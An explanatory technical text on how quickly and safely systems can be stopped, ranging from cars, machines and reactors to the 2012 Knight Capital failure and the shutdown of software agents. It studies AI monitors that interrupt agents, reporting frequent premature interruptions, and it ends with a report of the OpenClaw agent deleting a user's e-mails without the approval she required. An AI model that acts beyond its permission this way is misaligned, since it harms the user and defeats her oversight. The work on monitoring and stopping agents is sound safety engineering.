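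They then have to divide the interval between detection and reaction. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 requires this but gives very little guidance on how to do it. If a monitor reads the motor's output every 20 milliseconds and waits for five bad readings in a row, detection takes up to 100 of the 500 milliseconds. Waiting for 15 would prevent more needless stops from false alarms but leave only 200 milliseconds to bring the car under control.

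Chemical plants and refineries use the *process safety time*, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the protective system does nothing, and it can be much longer. Suppose a valve sticks open and lets 2 cubic metres of liquid a minute into a tank with room for 30. The tank would overflow after 15 minutes. If the alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the operator takes 8 to find the cause, and an emergency valve takes 1 to close, the flow stops a minute before the tank would overflow. An emergency valve that closes in a second would save less than a minute, while setting the alarm at a lower level could save several.

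Both intervals describe what happens if nobody intervenes, so they are only approximate limits for a system that does intervene. In the earlier example, the car would hit a wall 1.5 metres ahead after one second. If a safety mechanism cuts the motor after 0.8 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops just short of the wall after 1.2 seconds. It avoids the wall despite exceeding the one-second interval because braking slowed its approach. A more exact rule must include the car's position and speed as well as the time.

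### The recoverable region

Such a rule comes from *runtime assurance*, which engineers use when they want the performance of a complex controller they cannot fully verify. In the best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, a trusted monitor watches the complex controller and hands control to a simpler *backup controller* before the system enters a situation the backup could not handle.

The *recoverable region*, R, is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. For a car, a state consists of its position and speed, along with the positions of any obstacles. Let Reach(x, L) stand for every state that the system could get into within L seconds of state x, whatever the main controller does. The main controller may stay in charge only as long as

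Reach(x, L) ⊆ R

where L is the longest time the handover can take, including the wait for the monitor's next check. In words, every state the system could reach during the latency must be one from which the backup can still recover.

Consider a car moving at 20 metres a second, about 72 kilometres an hour, whose backup controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Braking alone takes v²/2b, or 400 / 8 = 50 metres, where v is the speed and b the deceleration. During the latency the car travels another v × L metres:

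| Latency | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 50 m | 70 m |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | 50 m | 54 m |

These totals assume that the car holds its speed during the latency. But the condition covers everything the main controller could do, and a faulty controller might accelerate. If it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car reaches 22 metres per second by the end of a one-second latency and travels 81.5 metres in all before stopping. With a latency of 0.2 seconds, it travels about 56 metres. A shorter latency reduces both the distance the car covers before braking and the time the faulty controller has to increase its speed.

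If the car holds its speed and an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, braking must begin within 0.5 seconds. If the obstacle is 50 metres away or less, the car cannot stop in time, however quickly it responds. Slowing down can make an existing latency acceptable. At 15 metres a second, the same brakes need only 28 metres, so an obstacle 50 metres ahead leaves almost 1.5 seconds to begin braking.

The condition is harder to check for software agents, because an agent that can run any command may be able to reach almost any state in its next step. Designers can limit what each step can do. If the invoice agent can pay at most €500 at a time, two more payments after the interrupt cost at most €1,000. With no limit, one payment could empty the account, and it hardly matters whether the agent stops in 8 seconds or 0.1.

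*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists three factors that make live monitoring more necessary: the stakes of an agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and the agent's *affordances*, meaning what its design enables it to do. In the condition above, the stakes determine which states count as harmful, reversibility enlarges the recoverable region, and affordances enlarge the set of states the agent can reach. The report classes transferring money and deleting records as irreversible, so by its criteria the invoice agent would be among those that most need monitoring.

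### Harm that grows steadily and harm that doubles

The time budget also depends on how harm grows. If it grows at a steady rate r, a latency of L seconds adds r × L, and halving the latency halves the addition. If it doubles every D seconds, the latency multiplies the harm by

2^(L/D)

The table compares a program that makes one new copy of itself every ten seconds with one whose copies also copy themselves, so the total number of copies doubles every ten seconds.

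| Time since the first copy | Steady growth | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2 | 2 |
| 30 s | 4 | 8 |
| 60 s | 7 | 64 |
| 90 s | 10 | 512 |

After ten seconds the two programs look the same, so an operator who judged the danger by the number of copies would have no reason to stop one sooner than the other.

The budget follows from the largest harm anyone is willing to accept, M, and the harm at the start, H₀. Under steady growth it is (M − H₀) / r, so accepting ten times as much harm buys about ten times as much time. Under doubling it is

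D × log₂(M / H₀)

With one copy at the start and a limit of 1,000, there are about 100 seconds to stop the agent. Raising the limit to 10,000 adds only 33 seconds. When harm keeps doubling, a higher limit adds little time, so shortening the delays is usually better. Every ten seconds saved, whether in detection, decision or the stop itself, halves the number of copies.

The formula holds only for the early phase, because any real process eventually runs out of machines, money or victims and can no longer double. The early phase is also when a stop can prevent the most harm.

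### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight did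 not require a second person to check the work.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending e-mails that named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff did not act on them.

Before the opening, Knight also received 212 customer orders for the opening auction. These set off Power Peg, which was still on the server that the technician had missed. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system detected that they were complete, but it had no way to send that information to SMARS.

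Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool raised no automatic alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

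In about 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, so it would have to buy them back later at whatever price they then cost. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a further $12 million to settle the charges.

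The per-minute figure is an average, and Knight did not lose the money evenly over the 45 minutes. Knight was still at risk after the orders stopped, because it held $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. A 1 percent move against all of them would have cost another $66.5 million.

The positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average. If they had all gone into the account with the $2 million limit, they would have passed it in less than a second. Enforcing that limit would have taken a program that checked it before each order, because a person watching a screen would have been too slow. Knight's bigger problem, though, was that staff had no procedure telling them when to disconnect the router. They saw the positions early but seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. They could have stopped the orders without knowing the cause, and an operator who is allowed to disconnect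 first and investigate afterward has a much shorter decision delay.

### How detection and decision use up the budget

People are often the slowest part of a stop. In driving-simulator experiments, drivers typically need several seconds to take over from an automated car, and they tend to take longer if they have been reading or using a phone. If a driver needs 5 seconds and the car is moving at 20 metres a second, it travels 100 metres before the driver brakes and another 50 before it stops. Cutting the brakes' delay from 1 second to 0.2 would save 16 metres, while a driver who was already watching the road and could react in 2 seconds would save 60.

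An automated monitor can react faster, but it has to know when to interrupt. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 language models in this role. They used DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,139 records of an agent at work that each drift from normal activity into danger. In one, an agent is about to delete a batch of files labelled critical. Each record has two marked turns: the first sign of risk and the *trigger*, after which the harm is irreversible. The monitor reads the record one turn at a time and decides whether to interrupt. It should do so at the first sign of risk or later, but before the trigger.

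GPT-4o did best, interrupting within this window and correctly naming the type of risk in 40.74 percent of records. Stopping the agent in time but naming the wrong type of risk counts as a failure. On timing alone, GPT-4o was neither early nor late in 68 percent of records.

On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61 percent of records and too late in 0.44 percent. In a flight-booking record, the small model Llama-3.1-8B interrupted at the second turn, when the agent was only moving on to the booking page. The first real sign of trouble, a mismatched name, appeared at the sixth turn.

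The low rate of late interruptions is weak evidence of good timing, since a monitor that always interrupted at the first turn would never be late. Every record also contains a hazard, so the test cannot measure how often these monitors would halt a harmless job. Sun and colleagues suspected that some models were reacting to alarming words, so they replaced words such as "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions moved into the right window, compared with only 27 for QwQ-32B, which had interrupted too early almost as often. These models are no longer the newest, and current ones may time their interruptions better.

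The test counts time in turns, so a monitor that takes a minute to reach a verdict scores the same as one that responds immediately. This is fair if the agent waits for the verdict before each action, but then the monitor slows every step. If the agent doesn't wait, the time the monitor takes adds to the detection delay. For example, if each step lasts five seconds and the first sign appears one turn before the trigger, a monitor that takes four seconds leaves one second to stop the agent.

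### Does a stop always come too late?

When detection and decision together take longer than the budget, the harm is done before anyone decides to stop the system, which is why some people doubt that stopping times matter. The table applies this test to the examples above. For the car, the time available is the time until braking must begin. The figures for the copying programs assume the same delays as the invoice agent, 40 seconds for detection and 20 for decision.

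| Case | Time available | Detection and decision | Left for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand passing a light curtain at 576 mm | 0.28 s | 0.03 s | 0.25 s |
| Car at 20 m/s, obstacle at 60 m, automatic monitor | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Same car, human driver | 0.5 s | 5 s | none |
| Tank with a stuck valve | 15 min | 13 min | 2 min |
| Invoice agent, €3,000 limit | 31 s | 60 s | none |
| Copies doubling every 10 s, limit 1,000 | 100 s | 60 s | 40 s |
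| Copies doubling every second, limit 1,000 | 10 s | 60 s | none |

The light curtain stops the machine in time because its designers placed it far enough away. The two copying programs differ only in how fast they double, but a person can stop the slower one with 40 seconds to spare and can't stop the faster one in time.

Stopping an agent after the time limit may still be worthwhile. If Knight's losses had grown in proportion to the length of the episode, disconnecting the router after 5 minutes would have limited them to about $51 million, about $409 million less than the actual loss. Disconnecting it at any time in the 89 minutes between the first e-mail and the market opening would have prevented all the unwanted trades. A late stop helps least where a single action does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database, because only a check beforehand can prevent it.

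Where the table shows "none", a faster stop mechanism will not meet the limit, but other changes can. A quota that blocks the thousandth copy before it starts works however fast the program doubles. The human driver could stop within 60 metres if the car were travelling at just under 35 kilometres an hour. The company could space its invoice agent's payments 12 seconds apart and have the agent check for the stop command before each one. If the monitor and the bookkeeper took as long as before, the command would arrive 60 seconds after the first fraudulent payment, and the seventh payment would not be due until 72 seconds after the first. The loss would stay at €3,000, but the agent would pay 300 invoices an hour instead of about 690.

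## Systems that must be shut down gradually

For most of the examples so far, we have assumed that a system does less harm the sooner it stops. The exception was the robot arm that may drop a heavy part when it loses power, and other systems are also dangerous to stop immediately. A driverless car that brakes hard in a motorway lane leaves the cars behind it little room to stop. A nuclear reactor needs cooling for weeks after shutdown, so cutting the power to the whole plant would be dangerous.

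A *hard stop* immediately cuts power, kills the process or revokes access, without controlling what happens next. A *controlled stop* keeps the system under control until it reaches a safe state. Which is safer depends on what the power does. A circular saw uses it only to drive the blade, but a crane may also need it to hold up the load.

### Three categories of stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. JVL, a motor manufacturer, reproduces the definitions in a product manual. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then removes it, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on afterwards. A second standard, IEC 61800-5-2, covers *drives*, the electronics that feed current to a motor. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*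 matches its three stop functions to the categories:

| Category | What happens | Drive function | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Safe torque off (STO) | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then power goes off | Safe stop 1 (SS1) | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and power stays on | Safe stop 2 (SS2) | No |

The last column follows wenglor's *Stop Category*, which reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. A category 2 stop leaves the motor powered, so the motor could start again if its controller failed. National rules may differ. *Stop Categories*, a reposted blog article, mentions a Canadian standard that permits category 2 for emergencies.

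Safe torque off, though listed in the table, does not actively stop a motor. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the motor coasts to rest if no outside force keeps it moving, and that the function is meant to prevent an unintended start. On a hoist, gravity is such a force. If the hoist loses torque and its brake takes 0.2 seconds to engage, a load in free fall drops 20 centimetres and reaches about 2 metres a second before the brake begins to slow it. Friction and gearing would reduce the drop, but a category 1 stop can avoid it because the motor holds the load until the brake has engaged.

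The designer chooses the stop category by assessing the machine's risks. According to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a category 0 stop must take priority over the others, so a controlled stop can always turn into a hard one. ABB's IRC5 industrial robot controller uses category 1 by default. The motors bring the arm to rest and the drives lose power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop* in the controller's manual.

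### The steps of a controlled stop

Suppose a robot arm is holding a heavy part above a bench when someone presses Stop. A controlled stop has five steps:

1. Freeze new goals, so that the program that plans the arm's movements can't send it anywhere else.
2. Hand control to the backup controller without a jump in the commands to the motors.
3. Follow a ramp, a planned reduction in speed.
4. Confirm the safe state by measuring that the arm is at rest and the brake holds the load.
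5. Remove power.

The cessation latency ends with the first step, and the remaining steps count toward the safe-state latency. If a language model plans the movements, the freeze also means the stop doesn't have to wait for the model to respond, because the motors no longer act on its output.

The handover is harder than it looks. Many controllers calculate their output from an *error*, the difference between the value they aim for and the value they measure:

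output = P × error + I × (sum of the error over time)

The designer chooses the constants P and I. The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term builds up as long as an error persists, which lets the controller hold a steady load with almost no error.

Suppose one joint of the arm needs 40 newton-metres of torque to hold the part. Nearly all of this comes from the main controller's integral term. A backup controller that starts with an integral term of zero would send almost no torque, and the arm would sag until the error had built the term up again. To avoid this, the designer sets the backup's integral term at the moment of handover to

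starting integral term = main controller's output − backup's proportional term

If the main controller is commanding 40 newton-metres of torque and the backup's proportional term is 2, the backup's integral term starts at 38, so the motor receives the same torque as before the switch. Engineers call this *bumpless transfer*.

Bumpless transfer relies on the main controller's last output being reasonable. If the arm is stopping because the main controller has gone to full torque, a backup that copies this output also copies the fault. The backup should calculate the torque that the arm's position and load require, and start from that torque if the main controller's last output differs widely from it. The handover also has to happen while the arm is inside the recoverable region, where the backup can still keep it safe.

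### Windup, and why feedback stays on

The integral term can cause trouble later in the stop, when the motor cannot slow the machine as fast as the controller commands. For example, a warehouse trolley moving at 4 metres a second might have a ramp that should bring it to rest in 2 seconds over 4 metres. If the trolley is overloaded and its motor can slow it at only 1 metre per second squared, half the planned rate, it takes 4 seconds and 8 metres to stop.

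Throughout those 4 seconds the trolley moves faster than planned, and its speed error, summed over time, equals the extra 4 metres it travels. If the controller adds 0.5 metres per second squared of braking for each of those metres, it commands 2 metres per second squared of braking when the trolley comes to rest. The motor then applies its full force and drives the trolley backward.

This build-up is called *integral windup*. The usual remedy is to stop adding to the integral term while the motor is at its limit. Windup can also occur if the controller keeps running while a brake holds the machine still, and the machine then lurches when the brake releases. This can violate the requirement in Kollmorgen's guide that resetting a stop must not create a hazard.

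A controlled stop should disable whatever gives the system new goals and leave the sensors and motor control running. With feedback, the controller can detect that the trolley is slowing too gradually and brake harder if the motor has force to spare. If the motor has none, the controller can still detect that the stop is failing. Replacing the feedback with a fixed braking program would avoid windup, but the program would suit only one load. If the trolley weighed twice as much as the designer assumed, the same force would slow it half as quickly and it would travel twice as far.

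### How much delay a throttle can tolerate

Some monitors slow a system down instead of stopping it. For example, a monitor might reduce the work rate of a group of agents when the queue at a shared server grows, and raise it again when the queue shrinks. This creates another feedback loop. If delay makes the monitor's readings too old, it slows the agents after the queue has emptied and speeds them up after the queue has filled again, and each swing can be larger than the last.

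Control engineers calculate the limit from two properties of the loop. The *crossover frequency* is the frequency at which the loop returns a disturbance at its original size, neither larger nor smaller. The *phase margin* is how much further the correction could lag at that frequency before it reinforced the disturbance instead of opposing it. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of frequency × τ, so the largest extra delay the loop can tolerate is

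delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

with the phase margin in radians. Suppose the phase margin is 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, and the crossover frequency is 2 radians a second. The delay margin is 1.047 / 2, or about 0.52 seconds. The same result follows from the length of a cycle: at 2 radians a second a cycle takes 3.14 seconds, and 60 degrees is a sixth of it.

This margin covers only delay that the designer has not already included in the calculation. It is also the point at which the swings stop dying out. With a delay of 0.5 seconds they would still fade, but very slowly, so designers normally stay well below the limit. The formula applies to loops that respond roughly in proportion to the error, so a loop that switches between full speed and zero needs a different analysis.

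A language model can throttle only slow processes. The slowest cloud model in Bajrami and colleagues' trials had a median response time of 5.9 seconds. If all of that time were extra delay and the phase margin were 60 degrees, a cycle at the crossover frequency would have to last more than six times the delay, or about 35 seconds. This might suit a tank whose level drifts over several minutes, but it would be far too slow for a robot arm. A designer can always make the loop tolerate more delay by having it react more gently, but it will then take longer to correct real problems.

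### Two stops of equal length

Two controlled stops can take equally long and do different amounts of harm. Suppose a process releases 100 litres of a pollutant a second, and its safe state is a release of no more than 5. In one design, the release decays exponentially with a *time constant* of 10 seconds, which means that it falls to about 37 percent of its value every 10 seconds. It reaches 5 litres a second after

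10 × ln(100 / 5) ≈ 30 seconds

In another design, the release falls in a straight line and also reaches 5 litres a second after 30 seconds. The safe-state latency is the same, but more is released in total. This total is the *exposure*, the level of the hazard added up over the time until the safe state. For the exponential decay, it is the time constant multiplied by the drop, 10 × (100 − 5) = 950 litres. For the straight line, it is the average level multiplied by the time, 52.5 × 30 = 1,575 litres. A third design that did nothing for 30 seconds and then closed a valve would release 3,000 litres.

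| Shape of the stop | Safe-state latency | Exposure | Steepest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 30 s | 950 litres | 10 litres/s per second |
| Straight line | 30 s | 1,575 litres | 3.2 litres/s per second |
| Full release, then sudden closure | 30 s | 3,000 litres | immediate |

The exponential decay has the lowest exposure because it removes most of the hazard early, but it starts more than three times as steeply as the straight line. If rapid change is itself harmful, as it is for hot glass, which cracks when it cools too fast, the straight line may be better despite its larger exposure.

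Exposure can also hide a brief peak. Suppose a plant has to shut down a heater and the pump that cools it. If the pump slows faster than the heater's output falls, the temperature rises during the stop, even though both machines are shutting down. The total heat may look acceptable even when the peak temperature damages the equipment. A test of a controlled stop should therefore record the largest such peak, or *overshoot*.

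### When the ramp stalls

A controlled stop depends on equipment that may be faulty, since a fault is often the reason for the stop. It therefore needs a deadline after which the system switches to a hard stop.

IEC 61800-5-2 offers two ways to shut down a motor gradually. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety subfunctions according to EN 61800-5-2* (2026) lists them as versions of safe stop 1, SS1-t with time control and SS1-r with monitoring of the deceleration ramp. SS1-t removes the torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has slowed down. SS1-r compares the motor's actual speed with the ramp and can react as soon as the two diverge.

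The difference matters when the ramp fails completely. If a robot arm keeps moving at 0.5 metres a second instead of slowing down, it travels 50 centimetres before a one-second timer runs out. With a planned deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a tolerance of 0.1 metres a second, a ramp monitor would detect the fault after 0.04 seconds, when the arm had moved 2 centimetres. In both cases the arm travels further while it brakes.

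The deadline has to be longer than the slowest healthy ramp and short enough to leave time for the hard stop:

deadline ≤ time budget − detection delay − decision delay − duration of the hard stop

Suppose a machine has a time budget of 2 seconds, a monitor that detects faults within 0.3 seconds and triggers the stop itself, and a hard stop that takes 0.5 seconds. The deadline can be no later than 1.2 seconds after the stop command. If healthy ramps take up to 0.8 seconds, a deadline of 1 second leaves a margin of 0.2 seconds on both sides. If they took 1.5 seconds, no deadline would work, and the designer would need a steeper ramp, a faster hard stop or a slower machine. The timer should run on separate hardware, like the watchdogs described earlier.

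For some machines, a hard stop is never acceptable. A drone that cuts its motors at 50 metres falls and can hit anything below it. When its shutdown deadline passes, the drone should trigger a second backup, such as a parachute, instead of cutting power.

A report on a controlled stop should therefore give at least these figures:

- safe-state latency
- exposure, in the unit that suits the harm
- worst overshoot
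- the deadline at which a stalled ramp becomes a hard stop, or what happens instead

The robot arm in the first section had a safe-state latency of 0.4 seconds. Its exposure, which is its speed added up over time, was the 15 centimetres it travelled. Engineers would still have to measure the overshoot and set the deadline.

### A car whose driver does not respond

Automated lane keeping lets a car drive itself on motorways and similar roads while a person stays in the driver's seat. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies how such a car must stop if it needs the driver and the driver does not respond.

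The car first issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. Meanwhile it keeps driving, and it may slow down but normally may not stop. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. The manoeuvre ends only when the car has stopped or the driver takes over. The system then switches itself off, and the car may not move again without manual input.

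The table shows the shortest stops these rules normally allow if the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at the limit.

| Speed | Distance during the demand | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19.0 s |

The 10-second wait and the braking limit in the rules both make the stop longer. The wait gives the driver time to look up and take the wheel, and the braking limit protects people in the cars behind. Suppose another car follows one second behind at 60 kilometres an hour, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the car behind stops with about 3 metres to spare. If it brakes at 8, the car behind needs about 14 metres more than it has and hits it.

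The regulation relaxes these rules when waiting would be worse. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than the ordinary limit. Even at that limit, a stop from 60 kilometres an hour takes about 4 seconds without the wait. If a collision is imminent, the car may use its full braking power. For an event it can foresee, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there. At 130 kilometres an hour, that means issuing it at least 524 metres ahead, unless the car slows down first.

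The driver can also switch the system off, but the switch must guard against accidental use, for instance by requiring a double press. The car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering at that moment, such as by checking for a hand on the wheel. This prevents a gap in which neither the system nor the driver is steering.

### When standing still is not safe

A car that has stopped in a live lane may still cause a crash. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 kilometres an hour only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre, so that they can reach a hard shoulder if there is one. The lane change normally may not begin in the first 3 seconds of the manoeuvre, so the stop takes even longer, but the car ends up in a safer place.

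Definitions of the safe state for cars have moved toward requiring the car to stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, originally defined the term as a state that minimizes the likelihood of a collision. Five months later, BSI changed the definition to a "stable, stopped condition" intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The newer definition is easier to test, since anyone can check whether a car has stopped. But a car can meet it by stopping where it creates a new danger.

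In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to the city's traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis should have stopped at each dark signal and then taken their turn, but many stopped and stayed there. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, by Jacobs, describes clusters of them motionless at intersections. The cars normally ask remote staff for help, but they sent more requests than the staff could handle.

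GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes each, which adds up to more than 50 hours of stationary cars. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and workers had to move about 60 cars by hand. Each car had stopped quickly and under control, so it would have passed a test that ended at standstill, but the harm depended on how long the cars stayed and what they blocked.

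After fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars stood in San Francisco traffic for so long that some ran out of battery, as SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports. Tow trucks had to remove some of the cars. The definition of a safe state for a car should therefore specify where it may stand, how long it can stay there and who will move it.

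The United Nations adopted rules for fully automated cars in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which such a car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Under the guidance, it could stop anywhere from its own lane to the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and the car's abilities.

### A reactor after the chain reaction stops

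In a nuclear reactor, a hard stop of one process requires another to keep running. The reactor makes heat by *fission*, in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. To stop this chain reaction in an emergency, operators or automatic systems trigger a *scram*, which sends neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. According to *Emergency Shutdown*, inserting all the rods takes two to four seconds in pressurized water reactors, the most common type.

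According to *SCRAM*, fission power drops immediately to about 6 percent of full power. After that, each drop to about 37 percent of the previous level takes at least 80 seconds, however many rods go in, because some products of earlier fissions release neutrons late. At that rate, it reaches 2 percent of full power after about 80 seconds and 0.003 percent after ten minutes.

The products of fission are also radioactive, and they keep giving off *decay heat* after the chain reaction ends. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7 percent of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day. A reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts would still produce about 70 megawatts at first and 10 after a day. *Shutdown*, a training text, gives a lower figure of less than 1 percent after about an hour, and Touran (2011) gives less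 than 1 percent within a day. The amount depends on how long the reactor had been running and at what power.

The difference between fission and decay heat is clearer in exposure than in latency. In the 1,000-megawatt reactor, fission power is 60 megawatts after the sudden drop and then falls with a time constant of 80 seconds, releasing about 4,800 megajoules. Even if decay heat averaged only 10 megawatts over the first day, it would release 864,000 megajoules, 180 times as much.

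An operator who timed a reactor's shutdown with an instrument that measures neutrons would record the end of the chain reaction but miss most of the remaining heat, which can still melt the core. *Shutdown* warns that the indicated power comes directly from fission, while the actual heat output drops more slowly. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors scrammed after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted.

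A nuclear reactor's control rods have a minimum speed for emergency shutdowns, called scrams, and a maximum speed for normal operation. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) explains that the rods must go in fast enough during a scram to prevent damage in every disturbance that engineers expect in the reactor's lifetime. In normal operation, designers limit how fast the rods can move, which makes some accidents less severe. For example, if a faulty controller started pulling the rods out, the power would rise more slowly.

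A reactor is therefore in a safe state only when the chain reaction has stopped, the cooling is working, and the plant has enough reserves to keep the cooling going. A day after shutdown, 10 megawatts of decay heat can still boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. If the pumps failed then and the plant had 400 tonnes of reserve water to feed in by gravity, its staff would have roughly 25 hours to restore cooling.

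## Stopping software agents whose actions outlive them

Much of what a software agent starts runs outside its own process and continues after that process ends. Suppose the invoice agent also orders supplies and passes some of its work to other agents. The table shows what can continue after the bookkeeper kills the agent.

| What remains | What stops it | What sets the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call in flight | A cancel request to the service that is running it, if the service accepts one | How soon the call reaches its commit point |
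| Queued job | Removing the job or pausing the queue | How soon someone finds it, and the length of the queue |
| Message already sent | Usually nothing, though a correction may limit the damage | How quickly the recipient acts on it |
| Sub-agent | A stop command of its own | How many agents have to pass the command on, and the length of their steps |
| Scheduled task | Deleting it from the schedule | How soon someone finds it, which may be after it has run |
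| Credential | Revoking it | How long services go on accepting it |

Killing a program can make a queued job run twice. Many queueing systems send a job to a worker program and wait for the worker to confirm that it has finished. If someone kills the worker before it confirms, the system sends the same job to another worker after a time limit. The operator should pause the queue before killing the workers.

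Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook because nothing happens until they are due. If the agent has scheduled a payment for the first of each month and the bookkeeper kills the agent on the second, there may be no sign for about four weeks that the payments are still scheduled.

A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use a service. Some services check with the issuer each time a credential is used. Others check only a digital signature and an expiry date, which is faster, but they accept the credential until it expires, even if the issuer has revoked it. If such a token lasts an hour and the issuer revokes it at a random moment in that hour, anyone with a copy can use it for another 30 minutes on average and an hour at worst. Killing the agent doesn't shorten this time, because a sub-agent may hold a copy.

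### Grace periods

Server software usually shuts down in two stages, a request and then force. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, is a typical example. It runs each program in a unit called a *pod*. When an operator deletes a pod, Kubernetes takes these steps:

1. It starts a timer, set to 30 seconds by default.
2. It runs a clean-up command, if the developer has supplied one. The time this takes counts toward the 30 seconds.
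3. It sends the program a request to terminate. The program can use the remaining time to finish its current step, save its work and exit.
4. If the program is still running when the timer ends, Kubernetes kills it. The program cannot refuse. If the clean-up command is still running, Kubernetes first allows a single extension of two seconds.

The 30 seconds are the *grace period*. A program can end the wait early by exiting, but only if its developer has written code to respond to the request. Without that code, a harness in a pod often keeps working until the timer ends. The invoice agent would send five or six more payments in that time.

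A grace period can also be too short. In the earlier example of an agent with a few 60-second steps, those steps filled 61 percent of the running time. A stop request that arrives during one of them has an even chance of arriving with more than 30 seconds left. If the harness checks for the request only between steps and the grace period is 30 seconds, about 31 percent of stops would end with Kubernetes killing the agent mid-step. A 60-second grace period would prevent this, but it would also give a misbehaving agent twice as long to act. A better approach is for the harness to refuse new actions as soon as the request arrives and use the grace period only to finish the current one.

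Deleting the pod may not stop the agent, because developers often tell Kubernetes to keep a certain number of copies of a program running, and it replaces any pod that is deleted. The operator has to set that number to zero. Kubernetes also cannot kill a program on a server that has lost its network connection. By default, it waits about five minutes before marking the pods on that server for deletion, and the programs may keep running until the connection returns. Expiring permits, described earlier, cover this case.

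### Cooperative cancellation

Agent frameworks often stop an agent by *cooperative cancellation*, which works only if the code being asked to stop responds to the request. AgentScope cancels a running agent's task this way. If the agent is paused, waiting for a person's approval or an outside tool, the developer's program sends an interrupt event instead. AgentScope then marks each pending tool call as interrupted by the user and ends the turn, so that the agent can accept a new message.

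The interrupt event has no effect on an agent that isn't paused. A Stop button that sends only this event would fail while the agent is busy, which is when someone is most likely to press it.

Marking a call as interrupted changes only the agent's record. An outside system that has already received the request may still carry it out. If the agent resumes and reads that a payment was interrupted, it might pay again. To prevent this, developers can give each payment a unique number, called an *idempotency key*, that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

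Python, the language AgentScope uses, also lets code catch a cancellation and carry on, although its documentation discourages this. The program that cancels a task should therefore wait for the task to end before reporting that the agent has stopped.

### Stop messages sent from a phone

A cancellation has to reach the program that runs the agent, and a message in the agent's conversation may not do that. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, described such a case. She had connected her e-mail to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages without waiting.

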